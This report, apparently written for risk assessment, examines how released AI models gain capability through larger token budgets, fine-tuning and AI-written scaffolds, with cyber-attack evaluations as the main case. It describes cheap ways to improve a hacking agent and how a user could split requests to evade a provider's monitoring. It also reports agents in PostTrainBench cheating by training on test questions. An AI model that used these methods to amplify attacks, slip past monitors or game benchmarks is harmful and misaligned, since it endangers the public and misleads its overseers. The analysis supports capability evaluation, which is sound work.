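AISI noted that its samples were too small to estimate success rates precisely, and that it could not fully separate the scaffold's effect from the model's. The scaffold also gave the models feedback on whether they had completed the task, which an attacker would usually find out anyway.

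A later AISI study, *More compute, more capability*, expressed the effect as a time horizon at an 80% success rate. For the best models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimated horizon on the narrow cyber tasks from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. For one recent model, the horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours.

The horizon moves so much because longer tasks need more tokens. AISI studied 78 of its own tasks and 211 software tasks from METR, a non-profit that measures the abilities of AI agents. It compared how long each task takes a person with the fewest tokens any agent had used to solve it. Tasks that take a person ten times as long needed roughly 5 to 10 times as many tokens. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and a failure on one of them may only mean that the model ran out of tokens.

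The 14-hour figure is uncertain. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the longest task in the set takes an expert 12 hours and only six take 8 hours or more, so the estimate probably extrapolates beyond the tasks. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. The evidence supports the direction of the change much better than its exact size.

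Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* objects to describing all of this as a gain from extra computation. A person also needs more hours for a bigger job, and as long as a model's cost stays at the same fraction of the human cost, the extra tokens are the work the job requires. On this view, the low limit was stopping the models partway through. The distinction makes little difference to a risk assessment, because someone who wants the job done will not stop the model at 2.5 million tokens.

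AISI also builds simulated networks in which a model has to carry out a whole attack. One of them, The Last Ones, represents a company network of about 20 machines. The attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. No model completed the attack with a budget below 30 million tokens.

AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* covers seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the largest budget. The person running the model needed no particular technical skill to get this gain, whereas most gains from scaffolds depend on someone designing the scaffold. The best single run completed 22 of 32 steps.

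Newer models have since completed the whole attack. In tests reported in May 2026, a later version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did so in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. These networks are easier targets than real ones because the model starts with access and nobody defends the network. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) tested both models, with their safeguards switched off, on a harder network with no deliberately planted way in, and both broke in.

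### Which models gain most

In AISI's studies, newer models gained more from large token budgets than older ones. Many models from before November 2025 levelled off early because they lost track of what they had done or could not recover from mistakes. For models released in the year before AISI's later study, the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. McFadyen and colleagues found that the newer models mainly solved harder tasks and solved them more consistently. They used fewer tokens for the same task only on some benchmarks.

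By contrast, newer models tended to gain less than older ones from ten separate short attempts on all five benchmarks where McFadyen and colleagues tested this, because they already got more out of a single long attempt.

A large budget therefore cannot make an old model perform as well as a current one. On The Last Ones, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped improving within the budgets tested, probably because it had reached the limit of its ability. *Benchmarks as Software* reports a similar pattern in small open-weight models. Versions of Qwen 3.5 and Gemma 4 solved many more tasks when they had more time, but levelled off at a lower score than the stronger models.

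The best open-weight models are now recent enough to make use of long runs. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, with 100 million tokens per run. It got as far through The Last Ones as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model less than seven months older. On average it matched the stronger Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to sustain a long plan. A better scaffold might help with planning, but more tokens would not necessarily fix either problem.

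### Where extra computation adds little

On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations that a grader scores against doctors' criteria, every model that McFadyen and colleagues tested levelled off within the usual budget of 16,000 tokens. Raising the budget to 10 million tokens added only 0.3 points, but dividing that larger budget among ten attempts and keeping the best raised the success rate from 50.1% to 78.4%. The models could write better answers than they usually gave, but picking those answers out relied on the doctors' criteria. When models kept working, they also sometimes replaced a good answer with a worse one. A small pilot suggested that another language model could pick out many of the good answers on some benchmarks, so ordinary users may be able to get part of this improvement.

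When models taking Humanity's Last Exam could submit as many answers as they liked and learned whether each was correct, their success rate rose by 25.2 percentage points after the first submission. Without that feedback, it rose by 9.3 points. The first figure is a poor guide to how much a user would gain on a question nobody has answered, because no one could tell the model when to stop guessing. It is more relevant to programming and hacking, where the model can run its code and see what happens.

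The gains are uneven. In *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a larger budget raised success on Cybench's hacking tasks but brought no meaningful improvement on BOTS v1, which tests defensive security work. One benchmark of each kind is not enough to show that attackers generally gain more from computation than defenders. METR (2026) expects agents' returns to spending to flatten sooner than people's on most current tasks, though it says this could change.

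Software tasks fall in between, and the gain depends heavily on the starting budget. AISI reports an improvement of about 25% on two software benchmarks when the budget rises from 1 million to 10 million tokens. But other evaluators already allow up to about 7 million tokens on one of these benchmarks and 16 million on the other. McFadyen and colleagues gained only 1.3 and 0.3 percentage points by going beyond those budgets.

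Even where more tokens help, they eventually stop being worth the money. Irregular proposed measuring the cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. On hard tasks this cost falls at first as the budget grows, because short attempts almost never succeed. It later rises because the extra tokens go to attempts in which the model has already made a fatal mistake.

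### How an expensive capability becomes affordable

Anyone who can pay for a long run can do one on the day a model is released, so a careful evaluator could find most of the gain from larger budgets before release. The rest comes later, from better methods of managing long runs and from falling prices.

The best-known price falls came largely from users switching to newer models, so they don't apply to old ones. Epoch AI tracked the lowest price of reaching a fixed score on six benchmarks, which fell 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the score. The price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) looked only at open-weight models, removed the effect of cheaper hardware and still found a fall of about threefold a year, but that figure also combines the effects of newer models and better ways of running existing ones.

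In AISI's comparison, a run of 100 million tokens on one of its networks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek V4-Pro also completed less of the attack. A new model that can do the same harm for less money increases the danger to the public, but it doesn't make the older model's weights cheaper to run.

For a fixed set of weights on rented hardware, the cost of a token is the hourly rent of a chip divided by the number of tokens it produces in an hour. Better software lowers this cost by increasing the number of tokens. The chipmaker NVIDIA compared results from the same type of chip, six months apart, on an industry speed test called MLPerf. In the test that simulates live requests, output per chip rose 2.77-fold for DeepSeek-R1 and 1.52-fold for the older Llama 3.1 405B. When the chips could process all the requests in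 bulk, the gains were 1.68-fold and 1.21-fold. *Nvidia says software cuts DeepSeek V4 token costs fivefold* (Tarre, 2026) reports a company claim of an improvement of up to five times in about a month. NVIDIA sells the chips, so it has an interest in reporting large gains. Gains are also probably largest soon after a new chip or model appears.

Rents can also rise. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* found that the price of a one-year contract for NVIDIA's H100 chip rose 38%, from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Before late 2025, most people in the industry had expected the H100's rent to fall as its cheaper-to-run successor became available. In Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, the median advertised price of the newest chips more than doubled between October 2024 and November 2026, while that of the oldest group fell by about 40%.

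An invented example shows how these factors combine. Suppose an open-weight model succeeds at a harmful task in 5% of attempts, the attempts are independent, and the user can tell when one succeeds. At release, each attempt costs $10, all of it chip rent, and the user has $100. The threshold is an even chance of at least one success, which takes 14 attempts. The table applies NVIDIA's two software gains and the rise in H100 rents, although these figures come from different chips.

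| Change since release | Cost of one attempt | Attempts for $100 | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $10.00 | 10 | 40% |
| Output up 1.52-fold, rent up 38% | $9.08 | 11 | 43% |
| Output up 2.77-fold, rent up 38% | $4.98 | 20 | 64% |
| Output up 2.77-fold, rent unchanged | $3.61 | 27 | 75% |

Higher rents cancel most of the benefit of the smaller software gain, and the model stays below the threshold, but the larger gain takes it across despite the higher rents. The model crosses when the cost of an attempt falls to about $7.14, even though it is no better at any single attempt than it was at release. Many small improvements could lower the cost that far without anyone noticing.

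The user could also spend the saving on one longer attempt. AISI describes a hypothetical model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. If every doubling of the token budget raises the success rate by the same amount, that amount is about 5 percentage points. Halving the price of a token would then add about 5 points for the same money, because the user could buy twice as many tokens.

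All of this assumes that the model has some chance of success. If it lacks a skill that the task requires, it will still fail, however many attempts cheaper tokens allow. When a closed model becomes cheaper to run, users save money only if the provider lowers its price.

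## Fine-tuning and automated scaffold design after release

Further training sometimes gives a model a skill it lacks, whereas letting it use more tokens on a task does not. Users of a closed model can change the prompt, tools, scaffold and budget. Some providers also sell fine-tuning, but they choose the methods and can inspect the training data. A person who has the weights can train the model on any data, by any method, without asking permission.

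### How further training works

Supervised fine-tuning starts from examples of good work, such as records of a stronger model repairing software. Training adjusts the weights to make the tokens that the model would have to write itself more probable, by lowering the sum of −log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_(t−1)) over those tokens x_t. Error messages and other text from the environment stay in the examples as context but usually don't count towards the sum.

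Reinforcement learning needs tasks and a checker instead of examples. The model attempts a task several times, the checker scores each attempt, and training makes the attempts that scored above average more likely. In a simple version, each attempt's weight is its score minus the average. If one of eight attempts succeeds and scores 1 while the others score 0, the average is 1/8, so the success gets a weight of +7/8 and each failure gets −1/8. If all eight fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from that task, so the model has to succeed occasionally before this method can make it more reliable.

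Self-training is simpler. The model attempts many tasks, the checker picks out the successes, and supervised fine-tuning on them makes similar work more likely. It also requires the model to succeed some of the time. Training on outside examples doesn't have this limitation, because they can contain knowledge the model never had.

### Gains in software repair

*SWE-RL* (2025) is a harmless example of reinforcement learning on a released model. The researchers trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open-weight model, on the histories of open-source projects. An automated checker gave each of the model's patches a higher score the more closely it matched the patch the project's developers had written. The trained model solved 41.0% of SWE-bench Verified, using a scaffold that chose among 500 candidate patches per problem.

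That 41.0% has no matching score from before training. The before-and-after comparison covers only the repair step, in which the model already has the files that need changing:

| Version of the model | Answers in the required format | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| As released, one answer | 12.2% | 5.4% |
| As released, majority vote of 20 answers | 44.6% | 16.6% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 96.2% | 29.6% |
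| After reinforcement learning | 95.6% | 34.8% |

The released model failed mostly because it got the format wrong. When its format was right, it solved the problem about 44% of the time, compared with 36% for the model after reinforcement learning. This comparison is unfair to the latter, since the released model probably got the format right on easier problems. Still, a more forgiving scaffold might also have provided much of the rise from 5.4% to 34.8%. The 5.2-point difference between reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning is better evidence of improved repair skill, because those two versions got the format right about equally often.

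*SWE-Dev* (2025) reports that fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct increased the share of SWE-bench Verified tasks it solved by 16.8 percentage points, to 18.0%.

The record is longer for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open-weight model that Alibaba released in 2024. *SWE-TRACE* (2026) lists scores for the original and for a version that another team fine-tuned in 2024. *SWE-Master* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports the later scores.

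| Version of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|
| As released | 9.0% |
| SWE-Gym-32B, fine-tuned in 2024 | 20.6% |
| SWE-Master, after supervised fine-tuning | 57.8% |
| SWE-Master, after reinforcement learning | 61.4% |
| SWE-Master, choosing among eight candidates | 70.8% |

The teams used different scaffolds, so training doesn't account for the whole rise. But a scaffold alone seems unlikely to have taken this model from 9% to about 60%. Nobody evaluating it in 2024 could have measured the later figure.

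Song and colleagues got most of their gain by training the model to imitate stronger ones. Two newer models, MiniMax-M2 and GLM-4.6, attempted thousands of repair tasks 3 to 12 times each. Song and colleagues discarded the failed attempts, the very long ones, and every task the two models always or never solved, which left about 12,600 records of successful attempts. Supervised fine-tuning on these records took the model to 57.8%, and reinforcement learning with real tests added only 3.6 points.

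Training methods also kept improving. Two months after SWE-Master, the method in *SWE-TRACE* brought Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model, to 38.9%. That was 5.5 points above Song and colleagues' best version of the same model.

### A hacking agent improved for under $36

Software repair isn't dangerous in itself. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) studied how far someone with little money could improve an agent for computer attacks. (This Wei is not the first author of the study on step-by-step prompting.) The group, based mainly at Princeton, used the same Qwen2.5-Coder-32B model with an existing scaffold for security contests, in which competitors solve puzzles to find hidden text and a program checks their answers.

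The tasks came from a contest for high school students. Wei and colleagues removed 10 of the 100 tasks because they no longer worked. They divided the rest into 54 for practice and 36 for testing, with a similar mix of difficulty in each group. The agent could learn only from its own attempts and from the checker, without help from people, other models or outside information.

They tried five ways of improving it within a budget of 8 hours on one H100 chip, or the equivalent on several:

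| Method | What happens | Needs the weights? | Use of the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated attempts | The agent starts afresh after a failure | No | Up to 33 attempts per task |
| Longer attempts | The agent may take more than the usual 20 steps | No | Gains end at 40 steps, after 2.5 GPU-hours |
| Prompt refinement | The model reads its failed attempt and writes advice for the next one | No | Up to 15 attempts per task |
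| Self-training | The model trains on its own successes | Yes | 7.1 GPU-hours, including tests |
| Workflow refinement | The model redesigns its own scaffold | No | About 2 GPU-hours per redesign |

The agent initially solved a test task in 58% of single attempts on average. Prompt refinement, the best method, raised this figure to above 81%, a relative increase of more than 40%, for less than $36. It beat retrying because the agent could avoid repeating a failed approach.

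The first percentage, however, is the success rate of a single attempt, while the second is the share of tasks solved in at least one of several attempts. Part of the gain therefore comes from repeated attempts. The gain is real for an attacker who can keep trying, but it doesn't mean that each attempt became 40% more likely to succeed.

Self-training improved the model with very little data. Wei and colleagues had the agent attempt each practice task once, then fine-tuned the model on the 33 successful attempts. After five passes through these records, it did better than the original model on the test tasks, whether it had one attempt or several. The model had already solved those practice tasks without training, so it probably learned to use successful approaches more consistently. After ten passes, it did better on single attempts at the practice tasks but gained less from repeated attempts,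 because its solutions had become too similar.

Only self-training required the weights. A user of a closed model could apply the other four methods, including the most effective one, though the provider might notice. The study is therefore good evidence that models can be improved cheaply after release, but the software results show more clearly what people gain by having the weights.

### Why it matters whether an attacker can start again

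Wei and colleagues distinguish environments that an attacker can reset from those that keep a record of what has happened. Someone examining a program on their own computer can restore the original file after every failure, but a login page may lock the account after a few wrong passwords.

Repeated attempts and prompt refinement work well in a resettable environment, where a failed attempt uses up only computation. Both methods spend the whole budget on the target task. When the attacker has only one try, the agent must already be capable before it starts. Longer attempts can still help, although the agent can't undo a bad step. Self-training and a better scaffold can also help, but the attacker has to develop them on practice tasks, which uses up most of a small budget. An attacker with a realistic copy of the target could practise on the copy, so the difference between the two settings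 also depends on how easy the target is to imitate.

A failed laboratory experiment uses up materials and perhaps weeks of work, so gains measured in tests that can be reset after a failure probably overstate how much a model would improve at laboratory work.

The results have other limits. The tasks were easy, the study used only one model, and each of the 36 test tasks counts for almost 3 percentage points. Wei and colleagues also tried repeated and longer attempts on two harder sets of contest tasks, but they tested the other methods only on the student contest. The checker was also perfect, which is rare outside computer security.

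However, the budget was tiny and the methods were simple. Wei and colleagues did not use reinforcement learning, web search or human expertise, all of which a serious attacker might add. OpenAI did use reinforcement learning when it tested, before release, how dangerous fine-tuning could make its open-weight model.

### Scaffolds written by AI models

In Wei and colleagues' workflow refinement, the model redesigned its own scaffold, but the results varied widely from one redesign to the next. The model received only an overall success rate for each earlier design, so it had little information about what had gone wrong.

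*Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) gave the designer much more information and used a stronger model for it, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, working as a coding agent. The designer read the code, scores and full records of all earlier scaffolds, worked out why they had failed and wrote new ones. The system tested the new scaffolds, saved the results and repeated the cycle. A typical search tried about 60 scaffolds in a few hours, without changing the weights of the model inside them.

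On a set of text classification tasks, the median scaffold scored 50.0% when the designer could read the full records and 34.6% when it saw only code and scores. Lee and colleagues think the method became practical only around early 2026, when coding agents had improved enough. If so, someone testing an older model at its release could not have used it.

With the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B, the best automatically designed scaffold classified 48.6% of test items correctly, compared with 40.9% for the best human-designed scaffold and 27.4% for a plain prompt. Almost all of the improvement over the human design came from predicting criminal charges and diagnosing diseases. On a chemistry task, the automated design did slightly worse than the human one.

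On olympiad-level maths, a scaffold that looked up similar solved problems raised five models' scores by an average of 4.7 points. Lee and colleagues had used only one of the five models to develop the scaffold, so a scaffold can help models that its designer never tried. However, an ordinary search method came within 1.3 points of this scaffold.

Lee and colleagues used the same 89 command-line tasks to search for scaffolds and to test them, so the designer had already seen the test tasks. The smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored 37.6% with the new scaffold and 35.5% with the best earlier one, a difference of about two tasks.

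### From 0.49 to 0.91 on four benchmarks

Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report a much larger gain in *AI4AI at Test-Time*. They asked stronger models, the builders, to write scaffolds for a fixed weaker model, the target. Their four benchmarks test reasoning about what other people believe and want. For example, a question might ask where a character will look for an object that someone moved while the character was away.

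Each builder received instructions, 195 questions with answers, and a way to call the target model. It could write any code, test it on those questions and revise it. Qian and colleagues then ran the finished scaffold on a test set of 3,900 questions, and the builder could make no further changes.

They did this 72 times, varying the builder, the coding software it worked in and the target. In 57 of the runs the target was OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, which had an average accuracy of 0.49 across the four benchmarks with a plain prompt. All 57 scaffolds improved on this, with an average of 0.76. The best, built by GPT-5.5, reached 0.91. The average is a better guide to what one attempt achieves, because 0.91 is the highest of 57 results.

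The plain prompt was also a weak starting point. Two of the benchmarks offer only two answers to each question, and GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.50 and 0.41 on them with the plain prompt, no better than guessing. A human-designed scaffold for such questions raised its score to 0.94, which the best automatic scaffold approached but did not surpass. The other target, Gemini-3.5-flash, started at 0.76 and gained only 0.11 on average.

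Much of the improvement came from ordinary code that answered questions without calling the target. In the 18 runs that Qian and colleagues tracked, code or fixed rules answered between 10% and 100% of the questions, and 86% in the best run. Runs where code or rules answered more of the questions tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of 0.72.

The clearest case is BigToM, one of the four benchmarks. Its answers often depend on whether a character saw something change, and the wording tends to reveal this. Several builders noticed the pattern and wrote programs that got every BigToM question right. Qian and colleagues regard finding such a pattern as a legitimate skill, but it is the builder's skill, and the resulting program would be little use for questions that follow another pattern. Code answered far fewer of the questions about free-form conversations (about 36% on average),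 which left more of the reasoning to the target.

### How far the automatic methods have come

Newer models are better at designing scaffolds. *HarnessOpt-Bench* (Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues, 2026) compared successive Claude and GPT models released over eight months and found that, in every series tested, the newest model wrote better scaffolds than the oldest. An old model's attainable capability can therefore rise when someone releases a new model that can write a better scaffold for it, even if people have no new ideas for improving the old one.

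The size of the gain depends heavily on the first scaffold. Ursekar and colleagues measured it as

g = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score),

which is the share of the distance to a perfect score that the new scaffold covers. On GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants, the average gain was 0.31 from a scaffold that did not work at all and 0.02 from a good one. On command-line tasks, the corresponding figures were also 0.31 and 0.02.

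In the main tests, the automatic designers started from weak scaffolds, and on two of the four tasks even their best results were worse than those of a ready-made scaffold that anyone could download. On command-line tasks, the best automatic design averaged about 0.45, compared with 0.61 for the ready-made one. The new scaffolds kept only part of their gain when Ursekar and colleagues moved them to other models, except on GAIA, where any working scaffold was an improvement.

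AI agents can also do the fine-tuning. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a small open-weight model that had not yet been trained to follow instructions, a benchmark to improve its score on, internet access and 10 hours on one H100 chip. The agents had to find the data, write the training code and fix any problems themselves. The chip time cost at most about $30 per run.

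The best agent, using Claude Opus 4.6, raised the average score from 7.5% to 23.2%. Adding solved examples to the prompt without any training gave 18.1%, so the training added less than the first comparison suggests. The developers' own fine-tuned versions of these models scored 51.1%. Some agents cheated by training on the test questions or submitting a model that someone else had fine-tuned. Rank and colleagues gave those runs the untrained model's score.

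Agents did better when the goal was narrow. One trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to write correct requests to software tools 89% of the time, compared with 67% for Google's own version. Google wanted a model that was good at many things, while the agent had to improve only one. Someone fine-tuning a model for a particular harmful task could also let its other abilities get worse. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) lists several systems developed since March 2026 that got better results on this benchmark by organising the agent's work more carefully.

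### Whose capability it is

In many of these cases, a stronger model helped a weaker one. A sceptic could attribute the gain to the stronger model and object that the weaker one adds no danger, because anyone with access to the stronger model could ask it to do the harmful task directly.

This objection does not apply to some gains, because no stronger model was involved. Wei and colleagues excluded outside help partly because it would obscure whether the model or the helper had contributed to the risk. They note that this question could matter in court, because American liability law may require developers to consider foreseeable modifications.

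Weak models can also improve their own scaffolds. In Qian and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.4-mini's accuracy rose by 0.17 to 0.22 when it wrote scaffolds for itself. Scaffolds written by other builders in the same coding software produced average gains of 0.27 to 0.31. *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (2026) describes a model with 8 billion weights that learned to edit its own scaffold. On the text classification tasks from *Meta-Harness*, it performed about as well as the system that relied on Claude.

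Where a stronger model did help, one can test the objection by imagining the old model replaced with a program that merely guesses. If the score would not fall, the old model contributed nothing. The objection holds for one scaffold that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote in Qian and colleagues' tests, in which code answered every question and scored 0.88. In the best run, however, GPT-5.4-mini still had to answer about one question in seven. The objection applies least to Song and colleagues' repair model, which works without its teachers and has most of its new skill in its weights.

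For assessing risk, it also matters how often the old model needs the help:

| Source of the gain | When a stronger model helps | If the helper becomes unavailable |
|---|---|---|
| Training on the model's own successes | Never | Nothing changes |
| Training on a stronger model's work | Once, to produce the examples | The new weights keep the skill |
| A scaffold that a stronger model wrote | Once, to write the code | The code still works |
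| A scaffold that consults a stronger model during each task | At every use | The gain disappears |

Qian and colleagues describe the builder's work as a "one-time reasoning cost". The work produces a program, typically about a thousand lines long, that anyone can copy and run. By contrast, the last 9.4 points of Song and colleagues' result require a language model to judge the eight candidate patches each time.

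A provider has far more chances to stop a user who needs repeated help than one who needs help once. Suppose a provider detects each harmful request with a probability of 10%, independently of the others. A user who needs the helper for 50 separate tasks then has about a 0.5% chance (0.9^50) of never being caught, compared with 90% for a user who needs it once. Building a scaffold takes many requests in practice, but they need not look harmful. The user could ask for a scaffold that solves innocent practice tasks and later use it for harmful ones.

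It is uncertain how much of the gain would remain after such a change of task. Lee and colleagues' classification scaffold beat a plain prompt by 21 points on the three datasets used in its design, but by only 6 points on nine new ones. The new datasets still involved classifying text, so a scaffold designed for repairing software might lose even more of its advantage when used for attacks.

Even help that a user needs only once does not always make the old model more dangerous. Song and colleagues' two teachers are open-weight models, so a person who wanted their skills could download them. The smaller model is mainly a cheaper way to get similar skills. The old model adds more risk when the helper is a closed model with good safeguards, because a user could get innocent-looking help from the closed model and apply it to an open one that no provider monitors.

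## How much room for improvement a well-trained model has left

Many of the largest gains so far were over a weak starting point, such as the plain prompt in Qian and colleagues' tests. Developers now train their models to use tools and carry out long tasks before release. If that training already brings out most of what a model can do, later gains will be small, and few released models will cross a threshold.

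### Adding to OpenAI's own training of GPT-4

In March 2024 METR published an experiment that separated the developer's contribution from what outsiders could add. METR assembled 195 tasks, such as repairing a faulty server, building a small web service and using the internet to answer hard science questions. It had not used any of these tasks to develop its agents. Each agent could use up to 500,000 tokens per task, and performance had levelled off by that point.

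The raw version of GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet trained to follow instructions, completed 5% of the tasks with a basic scaffold that offered only a command line and Python. OpenAI's June 2023 version completed 30% with the same scaffold. METR then added tools for browsing, editing files and structured reasoning. In its most elaborate agent, the model proposed eight actions at every step, and a copy fine-tuned on 8,947 human ratings picked one. That agent completed 38% of the tasks.

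OpenAI's training helped about as much as replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in the most elaborate agent. The further 8-point gain was not statistically significant. METR tentatively concluded that it is hard to make a model dramatically more capable if it has already been trained competently as an agent, but still expected substantial room for improvement.

The result doesn't rule out a useful gain. Each score had a margin of error of about 6 points. If the errors were independent, the margin on the difference would be √(6² + 6²), or about 8.5 points, so the true gain could be anything from zero to about 16 points. This range is rough because both agents attempted the same tasks, so their errors may not be independent.

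METR also faced limits that someone with the weights would not. It could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's service, which offered supervised fine-tuning but no reinforcement learning. It left out some obvious techniques, such as training the agent on human demonstrations. On the other hand, it included some groups of tasks only after an agent built on GPT-4 Turbo had succeeded at least once, which may have exaggerated the differences between agents. It also spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model, so the 5% may be too low.

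OpenAI's 25-point gain came from work done after the main training run. If a developer publishes or loses control of the raw weights, other people can try to repeat that work. Testing the raw model with a basic scaffold would miss most of what they could achieve.

### Commercial scaffolds against simpler ones

By 2026, companies had put a great deal of work into scaffolds for programming, and some readers doubted METR's time horizons because METR measured them with its own scaffolds. In February 2026, METR published a comparison of its scaffolds with the companies'. It ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Anthropic's Claude Code and in ReAct, a simple loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. It ran GPT-5 in OpenAI's Codex and in Triframe, where one copy of the model gives advice, several propose actions and others rate the proposals.

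To allow for chance, METR used a bootstrap, which draws new samples at random from the results and repeats the comparison on each. Claude Code gave Opus 4.5 the longer time horizon in 50.7% of the samples, which is no better than chance. Codex gave GPT-5 the longer horizon in only 14.5%, which weakly favours Triframe, but neither difference was statistically significant. Earlier tests with other Claude and GPT models had shown no major improvement either.

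A faulty set-up could have hidden an advantage of the commercial scaffolds, so METR read the records of tasks on which they did much worse. In some cases the scoring program had rejected correct answers because they contained spaces or line breaks, and METR rescored these runs. Opus 4.5 still seemed to be improving in Claude Code near the limit of 8 million tokens, but raising the limit to 32 million barely changed its time horizon.

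The way people normally use these products may explain part of the result. A programmer using Claude Code or Codex often checks the work and corrects it, but nobody did so in these tests. GPT-5 in Codex ended many runs by offering further help, although there was no user to reply. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code reached the last step of its plan, identified its solution as poor and submitted it anyway. METR thought that small changes, such as telling the model not to give up early, might bring moderate gains. It also thought that GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 made for Codex, might do better there, but doubted that its time horizon would be more than twice as long. Even a somewhat smaller gain could matter for a model just below a threshold.

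### Differences of up to 28 points on general questions

Scaffolds mattered much more in a study of GAIA, the set of questions for general assistants. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran five models with three scaffolds on 139 questions, with three attempts at each, after preregistering the hypotheses and analysis. One scaffold was a ReAct loop. Another divided the work among a planner, an actor that used the tools and a rater that could trigger more work. In the third, the model wrote a plan without using tools, then carried it out from a fresh prompt.

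These are the shares of correct answers on the 86 harder questions, counting runs that ended in a technical error as wrong:

| Model | ReAct | Planner, actor and rater | Plan, then carry out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8% | 69.8% | 65.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3% | 62.0% | 59.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4% | 42.6% | 22.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 69.4% | 75.2% | 86.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4% | 77.9% | 82.2% |

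The headline difference of 28 points is for Opus, but the table shows 14. Starace got 28 by excluding runs that failed because Anthropic's servers returned an error code that Anthropic's own software library could not read. All these failures were in the two scaffolds with a planning step. The gap would be 14 points if every failed Opus run with the planner, actor and rater had given a wrong answer, and about 32 if every one had given a right answer. The error occurred after the software had removed earlier web addresses from the model's record, which happens in long runs. Excluding the failed runs therefore probably removes some of the harder attempts, so 28 may be too high.

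The scaffolds also had different tools. ReAct had a web browser and no text editor, while the other two had a search tool and a text editor. Only the last two columns compare scaffolds with equal tools. Between those columns, scores differ by 4 points for Opus, 2 for Sonnet and 4 for GPT-5.5. Gemini scored 11 points higher when it made one plan and carried it out, but Haiku scored 20 points lower that way, or 26 lower without the runs that hit the bug.

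To save money, Starace also ran every model with its reasoning mode off, contrary to the registered plan. A scaffold that makes the model write a plan may replace some of the missing reasoning, so the gaps might be smaller in normal use, with reasoning on.

Starace had expected stronger models to depend less on their scaffolds. On the easier questions, excluding runs affected by a bug, the gap between scaffolds did shrink, from 25 points for Haiku to 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. On the harder questions, it showed no steady decline, at 26, 22 and 28 points. Based on the records, error handling may be part of the reason. On the harder questions, ReAct averaged 22 tool calls per attempt, while the other scaffolds averaged 9 and 6. When a tool call had failed, ReAct reached the right answer 38% of the time, compared with 57% and 51% for the others. These are averages over all five models, and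 the scaffolds' different tools could account for some of the difference.

### Scaffolds and the cost of a result

In 2026 Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analysed results for 18 models on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which records the accuracy and cost of AI agents. On most of its benchmarks, the same models ran with both a general-purpose scaffold and one designed for that benchmark.

They asked how much of the variation in performance at a given price comes from the model and how much from the scaffold. They converted each accuracy p to its logit, ln(p/(1 − p)), which gives more weight to improvements near the top of the scale. A rise from 94% to 95% counts almost five times as much as one from 50% to 51%. A regression on the benchmark and the logarithm of the price explained about 52% of the variation in the logit. Adding the identity of the scaffold improved the fit more than adding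 the identity of the model.

In the most extreme cases, a specialised scaffold reached the same accuracy for about a hundredth of the cost. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the price of a fixed level of performance usually falls about tenfold a year, so changing the scaffold could cut costs as much as two years of progress would. A saving of this size lets someone with a fixed budget reach a higher level of capability.

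These figures depend heavily on the general-purpose scaffold used as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues point out that many scaffolds would have looked impressive compared with a baseline that had no tools. A few poor scaffolds in the data would also increase the share of the variation attributed to scaffolds, even if no one had found a better one. Most of the scaffolds were tested on only one benchmark, which makes it hard to tell a good scaffold from an easy benchmark, and a scaffold designed for one benchmark may not work as well on others.

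The effects of changing the scaffold also varied between models. On GAIA, switching to the specialised scaffold helped some models and hurt others. On ScienceAgentBench, a set of scientific programming tasks, a scaffold that let models debug their own code made them consistently more accurate and cheaper to run. Claude models did exceptionally well with Claude Code on CORE-Bench, which tests whether an agent can reproduce published research. Gundlach and colleagues speculate that Anthropic may gain from developing the model and the scaffold together. If so, outsiders may find it hard to match the result with a model they have only downloaded.

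### Why these results can all be true

The studies measured different things. METR measured which tasks its agents could complete with millions of tokens, so a scaffold that did the same work at a hundredth of the cost would have shown no advantage. In the leaderboard analysis, the same scaffold would have looked like a major improvement. The benefit of a larger budget also depends on the task, since the studies of longer runs found large gains on hacking tasks and almost none on medical conversations.

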